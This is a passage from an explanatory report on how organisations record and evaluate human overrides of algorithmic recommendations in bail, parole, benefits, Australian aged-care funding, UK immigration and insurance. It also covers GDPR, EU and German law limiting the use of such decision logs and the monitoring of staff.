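Albright's explanation is that recommendations shield judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the release looks like the judge's mistake, but a judge who followed an official recommendation can point to the legislature. The evidence is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it, because nobody observed the judges' reasons. A finding about elections in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) also fits this explanation. Just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, and they soon returned to normal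 afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so following the recommendations more often did not make the decisions noticeably better.

The Kentucky study also makes it harder to define a good override. About 90% of cases fell into the low and moderate groups, yet judges had been releasing only 32% of all defendants without money bail. To match that practice, the state would have had to set the cutoff for recommending release without money bail at a risk score of 4, on a scale that ran to 24. It chose 14 because it wanted more people released. A judge who overrode the new recommendation might have agreed with the risk score but disagreed with the legislature about how much risk to accept, and outcome data cannot show who was right about that.

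### Parole officers and hiring managers

Georgia's parole system recommends a level of supervision based on a risk score from 1 to 10, and officers can choose a stricter or a more lenient level. Assamidanov and Powell studied 8,352 people whose scores were close to a boundary between levels. Officers overrode the recommendation in 26% of these cases.

| Officer's decision | People | Arrested again within three years |
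|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 6,157 | 62% |
| Chose stricter supervision | 1,254 | 55% |
| Chose more lenient supervision | 941 | 63% |

Everyone in the table was out of prison, so the researchers could see each person's outcome, but only under the level of supervision that person received. The raw figures are weak evidence of whether overrides helped, because the groups differed. For example, people given stricter supervision were slightly older and had fewer drug arrests. To account for such differences, Assamidanov and Powell rely on the random assignment of officers to people on parole. They conclude that stricter overrides reduced reoffending, while lenient ones had no significant effect on it and saved staff time.

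The claim of random assignment is less convincing here than in the bail court, since the paper describes non-random assignment as a common problem in parole. A bigger difficulty is that closer supervision might reduce reoffending for almost anyone. If so, the fall in reoffending after strict overrides shows only that supervision works, and an officer who imposed it on people at random would have got the same result. To show that officers had noticed something the score missed, the study would need to find that the people they chose benefited more than others with the same score would have. One of the two authors also works for the department that supervises the parolees.

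Employers also face selective labels, since they see job performance only for the people they hire. According to Angelova and colleagues, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that hiring managers who often overrode recommendations ended up with worse hires. Because the finding compares managers, some individual overrides may still have been correct. The comparison would also mislead if the managers who overrode most had the weakest applicants to choose from. In the bail court, by contrast, judges' override rates were not significantly related to how well they did. An employer might reasonably treat a high override rate as a warning, but the court would learn very little from it.

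### What randomisation adds to a log

All these studies rely on circumstances that nobody arranged for research. The bail judges' rota happened to assign cases effectively at random, the Allegheny fault depended partly on the case, and Kentucky's law changed several things on the same day. In each study, the researchers had to argue that the groups they compared were alike.

An organisation can remove much of that doubt by randomly choosing the cases in which the person sees the recommendation. Imai and colleagues tested pretrial risk scores this way in Dane County, Wisconsin, so the defendants whose scores the judge received should not have differed systematically from the rest. In the preliminary data, receiving the score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards.

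The benefits office could run a similar trial. Its software would hide the recommendation on a random 1,000 claims but still store it, along with a note that it was hidden. The results might look like this:

| Stored recommendation | Caseworkers investigated, advice shown | Caseworkers investigated, advice hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | 88% | 55% (110 of 200) |
| Pay | 0.75% | 3.75% (30 of 800) |
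| All claims | 18.2% | 14% (140 of 1,000) |

Showing the advice would raise the overall share of claims investigated by about 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 6.5. The first row gives a measure of reliance without anyone having to make a first judgement, but it can't identify the claims on which the advice changed a caseworker's mind. The office would also have to leave claims with hidden advice out of its override rate, since nobody can override advice they have not seen.

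Randomising which cases display the score lets a court compare totals, because the two groups of defendants start out alike. If judges who see the score detain the same number of people and fewer defendants reoffend, the score has helped. Selective labels remain a problem, because judges detain people with or without the score, and nobody can observe how those people would have behaved on release. The court therefore can't tell which detentions were unnecessary. Scores may also influence decisions in the cases where they are hidden, because a judge who sees them on half the cases may learn to guess them on the other half.

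A trial like this tests whether advice improves decisions, but testing whether overrides improve them requires the missing outcomes. The benefits office can obtain these by reviewing, after payment, a random sample of the claims that its caseworkers paid against the model's advice. No court could release a random sample of the people its judges had decided to detain, just as no county could deliberately show its hotline staff wrong scores about real children.

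If the office investigated 60 of those 240 claims and found nine that it should not have paid, it could estimate that about 36 of the 240 were wrongly paid, with a plausible range of roughly 20 to 60. By that estimate, the caseworkers' overrides would have spared about 204 honest claimants an investigation and led to about 36 wrong payments. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious the office considers each kind of error.

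## How recording overrides changes behaviour

If a caseworker has to explain every override and her manager counts them, she has a reason to accept recommendations she doubts. Her override rate then reflects the recording system as well as her judgement. This pressure can come from a legal ban, as in Australian home care, or from one extra box on a form.

### An algorithm that assessors may not correct

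Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has determined how much the Australian government contributes to an older person's care at home. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). The tool uses a "rules-based algorithm" to choose a funding level, according to the Australian National Audit Office's page *aged care single assessment system*. Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* reports that the eight levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, so a one-level mistake can change a person's funding by roughly A$5,300 to A$20,000.

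Under freedom of information law, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released internal documents that describe the calculation. It takes into account first what the person can do, then how well existing help meets their needs, and finally "compounding factors" that make their case more complex than similar cases.

The documents also show that assessors have little discretion. From November 2025 they could override the result only to recommend short-term programmes, such as restorative or end-of-life care, or a place in residential care. Assessors recommending ongoing support at home had to accept the algorithm's level. They could not move someone from level 3 to level 4, and the department made no exception for First Nations people. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early guidance had promised assessors an override function, but the government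 dropped it before the launch.

The software still had an override button for the permitted cases, and anyone who used it had to give a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides regularly and to raise any that broke the guidance with the assessor's employer, as part of managing the employer's contract. It promised a "supportive and educational approach" while everyone adjusted. But ANAO puts the value of these contracts at A$1.5 billion over five years, so employers had a reason to discourage overrides even if nobody threatened a penalty.

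A log kept on these terms can show whether assessors obey the rule, but not how often they disagree with the algorithm. An override rate of zero could mean that the algorithm was perfect, or that every assessor distrusted it but obeyed the rule. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* describes a Senate hearing at which officials could not say how often assessment delegates, who formally make the decisions, had challenged an outcome. One official told the senators that a delegate decides to run the algorithm and confirms that the answers describe the person accurately, which would mean that the software makes the actual decision.

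### The department's case for consistency

The department argues that the old system gave assessors so much discretion that people with similar needs got very different help, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the Senate hearing that 20–25% of the old care packages were approved at the highest of four levels in 2024–25, but that the share reached 60% in some jurisdictions. He also said A$4 billion in unspent funds suggested that some people had received more than they needed.

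The regional gap is the better evidence. Differences in age and health could explain part of it, but probably not all of a gap that large. Unspent money is harder to interpret, since it may also mean that no local provider can deliver the care.

A fixed algorithm removes one source of variation, because identical answers always produce the same level, but the answers still depend on the assessor. The tool contains 11 clinical questionnaires, each with its own error rate, and assessors complete about 24% of assessments by telephone. Two assessors who would once have chosen different levels may now enter different answers. An assessor who dislikes a result might also change the inputs, as the bank's loan officers did.

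Applying an algorithm consistently can also repeat its errors. According to Liao, the IAT repeatedly underestimated how urgently people with motor neurone disease needed help. In June 2026 the government announced a separate priority pathway for them. An assessor who had met such a patient might well have seen the urgency at once and could describe it in the form's free-text boxes, but the algorithm does not use them. In the bail study, the better judges seemed to gain their advantage from this kind of information, which the algorithm had not used.

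The evidence behind the tool did not show that human judgement was unnecessary. The department cites more than 22,000 assessments from a trial that began in April 2023. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data and considered it an important limit on its opinion that a person might still make the final funding decision. It did not examine whether the system would work well enough without that person. It also advised that a classification system should normally run for a period without affecting anyone's funding.

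### The Ombudsman's findings and the government's response

On 26 October 2026, Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report on the aged-care assessment system. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Assessors had no legal power to replace a result, even one they judged clinically inappropriate, and the public could not tell how their answers led to the result.

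Anderson called the IAT a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in one of the released emails that it was not a black box, because outside experts could examine it. Both statements could be true. The published rules covered the first two steps of the calculation but omitted the statistical formulas for the third, so experts could have checked the algorithm only if the department had shown it to them. The department published more information on 6 October 2026, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use it to reproduce a person's result.

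He also rejected the impression that the department had tested the current system. The department had cited its 2023 trial and over 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, but the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Orange City Life quotes his conclusion that "a reasonable person would, in my view, lack confidence" in the system's fairness and consistency.

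The investigation supports the claim that the department lacked adequate safeguards. It does not show that assessors would make better decisions than the algorithm, because it did not measure how often the algorithm chose the wrong level. Unlimited overrides could also bring back the regional differences that the department wanted to remove.

UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays a report by The Guardian, says that the department did not ensure that assessment organisations met the quality-control terms of their contracts, and did not check that every assessor had the required clinical qualifications. This fits poorly with the plan to monitor overrides through contracts. Contract managers may have favoured override counts because they are much easier to collect than evidence of a good assessment.

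Anderson recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision if a result was clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower procedure, in which assessors refer complex cases to the department. Anderson doubted this was enough. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithms should report in the first half of that year.

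The Senate passed a bill to restore overrides against the votes of the governing Labor party (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*), but Aged Care Insite reports that the bill has since stalled. In November a parliamentary committee also called for clinicians to be able to override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* says the committee wants them to be able to do this during the assessment, which would record their disagreement before anyone had to appeal.

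### What appeals can't replace

When assessors can't override a result, disagreement appears mainly in appeals. Older Australians have 28 days to ask the department in writing to review their funding level. Liao reports 989 requests since the tool became mandatory, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of them:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
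| Department confirmed the decision | 92 |
| Department varied the decision or set it aside | 132 |
| Applicant withdrew | 215 |
| Applicant had no legal standing | 102 |
| Not explained in the published figures | 65 |
| **Total** | **606** |

The department changed 22% of all the decisions in the table, but 59% of those it either confirmed or changed. At the Senate hearing, officials gave an earlier count of 24 changes in 181 finalised reviews, or 13%. A critic could fairly quote 59% and the department 13%, but neither figure is an estimate of how often the algorithm is wrong.

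The people who appeal are not a random sample. If assessments continued at the 2024–25 pace, the 989 requests came from fewer than one in 100 people assessed. Many applicants don't know how the algorithm reached their result, and appealing is hard for somebody who is ill or has no relative to help. Those who appeal may have stronger cases than average, or just more support. The 215 withdrawals are also ambiguous, since an applicant might have obtained a satisfactory reassessment or given up.

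Appeals also reveal errors mainly in one direction. Suppose the algorithm places 500 of 10,000 people a level too low and another 500 a level too high. If a tenth of the first group appeal and nobody in the second does, the department receives 50 justified appeals and no evidence that it overpays. If assessors could override results and noticed half of each kind of error, the log would contain 250 corrections in each direction. Some overrides would be mistaken, so the department would still have to check a sample.

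SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* reports that Anderson criticised the department for making too little use even of complaints, this weaker source of evidence, to detect faults.

A government that wants uniform decisions could still record disagreement. The form could ask assessors which level they would choose, without letting their answer affect the funding. If assessors across the country consistently chose a higher level for people with one illness, the department would have a reason to examine the algorithm. If each assessor disagreed with the algorithm about different people, the department's case for consistency would look stronger. The question would work best if assessors answered it before seeing the algorithm's result, as with any first judgement.

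### A written reason to reject, one click to accept

UK Home Office officials can reject recommendations from the Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool, but doing so reportedly takes more work than accepting them. The tool suggests which immigration case an official should consider next or what action to take. The campaign group Privacy International obtained redacted manuals and impact assessments after a freedom of information dispute that lasted about a year.

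The Guardian reported in November 2024 that, according to training manuals, Home Office officials who rejected a recommendation about returning someone to their home country had to tick boxes and write an explanation. To accept a recommendation, they clicked "accept" and confirmed that other Home Office systems were up to date. Privacy International feared that this difference would lead officials to approve recommendations without examining them.

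The Home Office described IPIC as a rules-based workflow tool that makes immigration enforcement more efficient. It said that a caseworker reviews every recommendation and considers each case on its merits, but it declined to comment on whether the form favoured acceptance. Describing the tool as rules-based doesn't resolve that concern, because officials can be just as tempted to approve a recommendation from a simple set of rules as one from a complex model. A requirement to consider each case is also not evidence that officials do so.

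The form asks people to explain rejecting the advice but not accepting it. This imbalance is a problem, although there are sensible reasons for it. Rejections are usually rarer and can reveal faults in the system, and a manager may want to know why an official departed from a policy that the rules express.

A small calculation shows how that can distort the results. Suppose a right decision is worth 10 points to a caseworker and a wrong one nothing. If she is 60% sure that the model is wrong, overriding it is worth 6 points on average and accepting it 4. An explanation that costs her 2 points of effort cancels the difference. In general:

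**She overrides if 10 × (chance the model is wrong) − cost of overriding > 10 × (chance the model is right)**

Suppose she now reviews 90 claims on which she thinks the model is probably wrong. She is 55% sure on 40 of them, 70% sure on 30 and 90% sure on 20, and her estimates are accurate.

| Cost of overriding | How sure she must be | Overrides | Overrides that are right | Right decisions on all 90 claims |
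|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Over 50% | 90 | 61 (68%) | 61 |
| 2 points, for a written reason | Over 60% | 50 | 39 (78%) | 57 |
| 6 points, if her manager also questions her | Over 80% | 20 | 18 (90%) | 45 |

As overriding takes more effort, a larger share of her overrides are right, but she makes fewer right decisions overall. An auditor who looked only at overrides would conclude that requiring a reason had improved her judgement. The errors caused by the requirement would be among the claims where she accepted the recommendation and did not have to give a reason.

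The calculation depends on her doubts being well founded. Most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, so discouraging their weaker overrides might have improved the results. An organisation therefore needs evidence on the quality of overrides before making them harder. Even then, requiring a written reason discourages overrides by people who are unsure or busy, who may not be the people with the worst judgement.

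Real behaviour only partly fits this account. Polish counsellors, who had to justify every change, rarely changed a profile. But doctors dismiss most medication alerts, even though prescribing software often prompts them for a reason. They have a strong motive to continue with the prescription, and picking a stock phrase from a list takes little effort. The Home Office could measure the effect by dropping the requirement for a written explanation in a random group of cases and comparing the rejection rates.

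### The naviHealth allegations

A performance target can put more pressure on staff than having to fill in a form. naviHealth, owned by the US insurer UnitedHealth, manages care for older people after they leave hospital. Its software, nH Predict, estimates how many days a patient will need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. In November 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported, from internal documents and interviews with former employees, that managers wanted stays to remain within 1% of the predicted length, down from 3% previously. Employees who missed the target reportedly risked discipline or dismissal.

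A margin of 1% on a 20-day prediction is less than five hours. If the target applied to every patient, an employee had no practical freedom to disagree with the prediction. If it applied to an average, she had some, but giving one patient more time could mean giving others less. With 20 patients each predicted to stay 20 days, she could exceed the total by four days. If one patient needed an extra week, the other patients' stays would have to total three days less than predicted.

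UnitedHealth denies that the software decides whether it pays for care. It says the prediction is a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare rules and the terms of the patient's plan. This answers the charge that the software formally makes the decision, but is less convincing on the charge about the target, because a guide can control the outcome if a manager judges staff by how closely they follow it.

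Patients' families sued in federal court in Minnesota in 2023. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of their claims but allowed two to continue, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts. The families argue that their plans promised decisions by medical professionals. As in the Cigna case, a ruling at that stage does not establish whether the allegations are true.

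The complaint also alleges that patients won more than 90% of their appeals, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. The first figure can't show the software's error rate, although the families present it that way. The Australian figures have the same limitation. The second figure, if correct, suggests that appeals corrected few of the mistakes.

Decision records would be much better evidence if they showed, for each patient, the first prediction, any later change to it, the employee's own assessment, the day payment stopped and the reason. If the target influenced decisions, unusually many payments would stop on or just before the predicted day, and more would do so after managers cut the margin from 3% to 1%. Some clustering would appear even without pressure, because good predictions are often close, so the change after the cut would be more informative than the clustering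 itself.

### Asking for reasons in both directions

One remedy is to ask for a written reason for acceptances as well as overrides, as the benefits office already does with its reason codes. The organisation then also learns why people agree. Unlike a click alone, a caseworker's note such as "rent has risen, tenancy agreement confirms it" gives an auditor something to check.

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students in a flight simulator an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. The experiment did not test whether a reason box on a form would help, and the students were not handling hundreds of similar cases a week.

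A review by Lerner and Tetlock, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), helps explain when such a requirement works. People tend to think more carefully if they know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to somebody whose views they don't know. If they do know that person's views, they tend to shift towards them. Australia's assessors knew that the department wanted them to accept the algorithm's result, so if they had been required to record a reason for accepting it, they would probably have just written that they agreed.

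The most likely failure is that caseworkers give boilerplate reasons. A caseworker who has to justify every payment may paste in "agree with model" 400 times a year. The office could ask her for the fact in the file that best supports her decision, then look for identical answers. But she can learn to paste facts from the model's summary, and writing reasons may leave her less time to read the file.

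### Asking on a random sample of claims

The benefits office's software could request a written reason for a random 10% of decisions, with the same probability for acceptances and overrides. This would keep accepting and overriding equally easy without requiring a written reason for every claim.

| Rule | Reasons for overrides | Reasons for acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Every override | 300 | 0 |
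| Every decision | 300 | 9,700 |
| Random 10% of decisions | About 30 | About 970 |

Each caseworker would write about 50 reasons a year, and overriding a recommendation would not make her more likely to be asked for one. If the software showed her, when she opened a claim, that she would have to give a reason, she might read only those claims carefully. The office should therefore tell staff that it may ask about any decision, and choose which decisions to ask about after caseworkers have entered them. The caseworker would have to answer without changing her decision, or the log would have to keep both versions of the decision.

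The office loses about 270 written explanations of overrides, which are often the most useful for finding faults in the model. It could recover some of that information by asking for a one-click reason code on every claim. It should not sample overrides more heavily, because staff would soon notice that disagreement led to more paperwork.

The argument for sampling is based on these incentives and calculations, and the office could test it with little effort. It could assign half its caseworkers to the random sample and half to the old rule, then check whether the first group overrode more recommendations and whether the extra overrides were right. With ten people in each group, one unusual caseworker could affect the result, so it would be better for every caseworker to spend some months under each rule.

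### Keeping audits out of staff appraisals

Neither remedy will help much if a manager ranks caseworkers by their override rates. Staff will accept advice they doubt if they fear a high rate, and will reject correct advice if the manager demands more overrides as proof of independence. The people who audit human oversight should therefore be separate from those who decide on pay, promotion or dismissal.

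Aviation offers a precedent. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence, set up a programme for pilots and others to report safety problems. In 1976 it handed the collection and analysis of the reports to NASA, which can't suspend licences and removes names from the reports. NASA has since received well over a million. This is good evidence that people will report problems to an organisation that can't punish them, although pilots who report also get some protection from penalties. It doesn't show that caseworkers would override advice more accurately.

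In the benefits office, an auditor could see a code, such as C-14, instead of each caseworker's name, and give managers only office-wide totals. Results from inserted test cases would need the same protection. Employee-privacy law may require some of these measures anyway.

Complete separation would be a problem because the office has to act if one caseworker approves hundreds of claims without opening them. Under the AI Act, it would also have to assign oversight to competent people, which it can't do if nobody may learn who is failing. A workable rule would let the auditor identify a caseworker only for conduct defined in advance, such as repeatedly deciding claims without opening the files, and never for her override rate alone. The office should write this rule down and log every time someone looks up a name. If caseworkers suspect that their manager can look up C-14's name whenever he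 likes, they have the same reason as before to click "accept".

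## Privacy of the people in the records

The decision record for claim 28-04417 contains information about both the claimant and the caseworker. It includes the claimant's rent, the model's score for him and the result of the investigation. It also shows that caseworker C-14 reached a correct judgement after seven minutes and abandoned it after another two.

The interests of the claimant and the official who ordered the investigation can conflict. He may want to know who she is and how carefully she read his file, but she may not want him to have her name and a record of her mistake. If her screen had left out his earnings, she would need a copy of his data to clear herself, even if he wanted the office to delete it.

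Under the GDPR, both the employee who opens a file and the customer it describes have rights over the record. In *Pankki S* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU accepted that a log of who opened a customer's file contains personal data about the employee and can also be personal data about the customer. It can be the customer's data only because it is linked to their file. Mondaq's *insight into personal data processing includes log files* explains that a log of staff entering and leaving a building is not data about the people whose files are inside.

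### Purpose, minimisation and storage limits

Three principles in Article 5 of the GDPR matter most for the benefits office. Purpose limitation requires the office to collect personal data for specific, stated purposes and not to use the data later in ways incompatible with those purposes. Data minimisation limits it to the data it needs for those purposes. Storage limitation lets it keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purposes require.

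The office therefore has to decide what the record is for before the first entry, and each purpose justifies different fields. Deciding an appeal requires the claimant's data. Checking human oversight requires the first judgement and the times, but rarely the claimant's address. Checking whether the model is getting worse doesn't require knowing which caseworker handled a claim. Keeping data because it might be useful one day is not a specific purpose. Using times recorded for oversight to set bonuses would be a different purpose, and probably an incompatible one.

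The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs doesn't settle the privacy questions. Datenschutz notizen points out that logs often contain the names of the people operating the system, so the storage rules protect staff as well as claimants. The Act doesn't expressly require the office to record a first judgement or a reason code, so the office needs its own justification for recording them.

This belongs in a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires before processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) uses such assessments and other GDPR documents to check compliance with the AI Act's record-keeping duties, so one careful assessment could be used for both laws. The assessment should cover the caseworkers as well as the claimants.

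### What each deletion costs

The table covers the record for claim 28-04417. It uses the periods suggested earlier, nine months for full inputs and two years for core records.

| Field | What the office can do | Evidence it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | Delete it with the core record after two years | Any link to an outcome that arrives later |
| Times | After nine months, keep only the date and two durations: seven minutes before the advice and two after | Whether the decision coincided with a system fault or with 30 other decisions |
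| Model version | Keep it, since it describes neither person | None |
| Inputs | Hold a reference to a separate copy, and delete the copy after nine months | The ability to rerun the claim, and any fact missing from the core record |
| Score and threshold | Keep them for two years | None during that time |
| Screen | Store the values displayed and the layout number instead of a picture | Display faults, such as a warning cut off at the edge |
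| First judgement | Ask for it on a random 10% of claims | Switch rates for individual caseworkers |
| Final decision | Keep it for two years | None during that time |
| Reason code | Keep the code, but delete any free text after nine months | Details that might reveal an unfamiliar fault |
| Reviewer | Store a number instead of a name | Immediate knowledge of whom to ask about a claim |
| Later outcome | Keep the result and date, and leave the investigator's report in the claim file | The reason the claim turned out to be correct |

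It is usually better not to keep a picture of the caseworker's screen. The picture might include another claimant's name or a private message to the caseworker, and few investigations need it. But the office must keep the values the screen displayed. Allegheny County could find out which wrong scores its hotline staff had seen only because it had stored the scores as displayed.

If a caseworker approves 30 claims in one click, the exact time links them, and shortening the times after nine months would remove that link. The separate code for batch approvals suggested earlier would preserve the link without revealing when she took breaks.

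The free-text field is the riskiest for people outside the case. A caseworker explaining why she paid a claim might mention the claimant's depression or a former partner's drinking. Anyone who reads the log could find these facts, even though the model never used them. A short warning beside the text box would help, as would a list of reason codes good enough that few caseworkers need it.

### What a person can learn from the log

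In *Pankki S*, J.M. was both an employee and a customer of a Finnish bank. In 2014 he learned that colleagues had looked at his customer data several times in November and December 2013. The bank later dismissed him. On 29 May 2018, four days after the GDPR began to apply, he asked the bank who had looked at his data, when and why.

The bank told J.M. why it had checked his records but withheld the names of the employees who did so. J.M. had advised a customer who was owed money by someone with the same surname as his. The bank wanted to know whether J.M. was the debtor, which could have created a conflict of interest, and the checks cleared him. Finland's data protection authority supported the bank's refusal to name the employees because it considered the log data to be about them rather than J.M.

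The Court of Justice disagreed with that reasoning but gave J.M. only part of what he wanted. It ruled that people have a right to know when and why their data was consulted, even if this happened before the GDPR applied. The dates help a person check whether the organisation had a lawful reason at the time, and the number of consultations can show whether the stated purpose is believable. People can obtain the names of employees who acted on the employer's instructions only if they need them to exercise their rights effectively, and the organisation must take the employees' rights into account.

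In the benefits office, the claimant could therefore learn that somebody opened his file in March to decide his claim. If the log also showed that the file was opened three times in June with no stated purpose, he would have a good reason to complain. The data protection authority could then demand the names of the people who opened it and check them without passing them on. The Court suggested that J.M. could ask the authority to do this.

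The claimant might suspect that his former wife, who works at the office, has been reading his file. A list of everyone who opened it would expose staff who did nothing wrong. The office could instead tell him whether she was among them. This fits the judgment, under which organisations should, where they can, choose ways of answering that don't infringe other people's rights. Her claim to anonymity would also be weaker if she had opened the file without instruction from the office, because the Court's ruling on names concerned employees who followed their employer's instructions.

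The Court also repeated that personal data include opinions and assessments about a person. Caseworker C-14's first judgement, "pay", is an assessment of the claimant's case, so he could probably ask for it along with the recommendation. He would then know that the model's recommendation had changed her mind, which would help his appeal far more than knowing her name. However, the Court was not dealing with a record like this, and another court might weigh the caseworker's interests differently.

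### Access logs in police work

Police forces, prosecutors and prisons in the EU follow a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive, when they process personal data to deal with crime. Unlike the GDPR, it expressly requires access logs. Article 25, in the part headed *CHAPTER IV Controller and processor*, tells EU countries to make these bodies log at least six operations in their automated systems:

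- collecting data
- altering them
- consulting them
- disclosing them, including by transfer
- combining them
- erasing them

When someone consults or discloses data, the log must make it possible to establish the date, time and justification. It must also identify, as far as possible, the person who did so and whoever received the data. The data protection authority can ask to see the logs.

Under Article 25, a Spanish police officer who opened a woman's VioGén file would leave a log entry, but the rule doesn't require a record of the risk level he saw or whether he changed it. Comparing these log entries with a record of decisions could reveal officers who confirmed a risk level without opening the file.

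Article 25 also allows the logs to be used "solely" for checking that processing was lawful, for self-monitoring, for keeping data secure and intact, and for criminal proceedings. These purposes do not include ranking officers for promotion by how many files they open. Self-monitoring does include internal disciplinary proceedings, so a police force can use the logs to discipline an officer who looks up his neighbours.

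The same limit could hurt the people in the files. Suppose a woman sues the police for underestimating the danger she was in. On a literal reading, she could not use the access log in her civil case unless the court decided that her claim was a way of checking whether the processing was lawful, although prosecutors could use the log in a criminal case. A researcher studying how officers rely on risk scores would face a similar obstacle. A force that wants to study reliance should therefore keep a separate decision record that states this purpose, rather than rely on its security logs.

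The directive wouldn't apply to the benefits office's ordinary work, because deciding who receives a payment is not law enforcement. A short list of permitted uses would still suit the office, because checking whether a use is on the list is easier for a caseworker than arguing about whether it is compatible with the original purpose.

### Limits on monitoring employees

In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of its works council, the employees' elected representatives, before it introduces technology "intended" to monitor staff behaviour or performance. The research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament, cites this rule from section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. A public benefits office would deal with a staff council under separate but similar legislation.

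According to Hornung and Lurtz (2018), German courts interpret "intended" broadly and ask only whether the technology is objectively suitable for monitoring. A log that connected every decision to C-14 would meet that test even if the office built it only for appeals. The works council could then negotiate over who sees the numbers, how long the office keeps them and what managers may do with them.

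The digital industry association Bitkom (2023) wants to limit the rule to cases where the employer actually uses data to monitor people. It has a point, since almost all office software records who did what, and under the courts' test each new program can require negotiations. But employees usually can't see what their manager looks at, so they may override less if they suspect, even wrongly, that someone is counting.

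Agreement is not always enough. In *1 ABR 46/15* (2017), Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) considered an insurer with 38 claims offices. A conciliation committee had approved a system that measured each claims handler's completed work, backlog, telephone calls and other tasks every week. The insurer wanted to spread work more evenly and understand why some offices were more productive.

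The system came with many of the safeguards that the benefits office might choose:

| Safeguard | How it worked |
|---|---|
| Thresholds | A report displayed a handler's figure only if it differed from the group average by a set margin, often 10% or 20% |
| Access | Only the handler and the immediate group leader could see individual figures |
| Anonymous warnings | If a deviation persisted, the office head received an email naming the group but not the handler |
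| Time limits | Managers lost access to short-term reports after 12 weeks and to half-yearly reports after 26 |
| Paper copies | Managers had to destroy printouts within the same periods |

The insurer argued that these limits prevented excessive pressure on staff. Two lower courts upheld the system, but the Federal Labour Court struck it down. It ruled that permanently recording, storing and analysing handlers' individual work steps throughout their working hours was a serious intrusion into their personality rights, and that the insurer's interests did not outweigh it.

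Override records have a stronger justification than comparing the productivity of offices, because they exist partly to protect claimants, who can lose their income through a bad decision. They also cover only decisions, not every telephone call. But deciding claims is most of a caseworker's job, so a permanent weekly chart of each person's times and overrides would come close to what the court rejected. It is safer to store the records for appeals and oversight, publish totals, and examine one person's decisions only for a reason defined in advance. No ruling on override records confirms that this would be enough.

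### A rule that protects people who override

The *Platform Work Directive* (Directive (EU) 2024/2831) requires companies that organise work through apps, such as ride-hailing and food delivery firms, to appoint enough people to oversee their automated systems and to give them the authority to override automated decisions. Article 10(2) protects these people from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job.

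The directive has separate protections for the workers being managed. Platforms may not use their automated systems to process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, or to collect data while workers are not offering or performing work. Platforms must also tell workers what the systems monitor and ask for their views when assessing the risks to their privacy. These rules protect a driver whose account the software has flagged for suspension, but the employee who reviews the suspension depends mainly on Article 10(2).

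An override record would be important evidence in a dispute about that article. Suppose a platform dismisses a reviewer who rejected 30% of the suspensions its software proposed. She says the platform punished her for overriding the software, and the platform says she was careless. A court would need to know whether her overrides were right and how the platform treated colleagues who made as many mistakes by accepting the software's proposals. Deleting her record early might protect her from monitoring but leave her unable to prove her case.

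EU countries had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, but most did not. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that by late November only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, and that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. Lithuania became the fourth by the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Until a country writes the directive into its law, an employee there generally can't enforce it against a private company.

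The directive would not cover the benefits office, which is not a digital platform. The office could still make the same promise in its agreement with staff representatives. Australia's health department, which planned to monitor assessors' overrides through their employers' contracts, made no comparable promise in the documents it released.

### How well the usual protections work

Replacing a caseworker's name with a pseudonymous number, such as C-14, hides her identity from a casual reader. The key that matches numbers to names should be in a separate system, and her manager should not hold it. But the record is still personal data as long as someone can reasonably work out who she is, which may be possible without the key. Suppose four of the 20 caseworkers don't work on Fridays, and only one of those four was on leave in the first week of May. If C-14 has no decisions logged on Fridays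 or in that week, a manager with the staff rota can identify her.

The office can make this harder by showing auditors the month of each decision instead of the day. It could also give everyone a new number every six months, but each number would then cover only about 250 decisions, too few to measure one person's override rate well.

Access controls protect the decision records from curious colleagues, but much less from people with permission to open them. The office needs to log who opens the records, which creates new data about auditors and managers. That log can be simple, with a name, a time, a case number and a reason.

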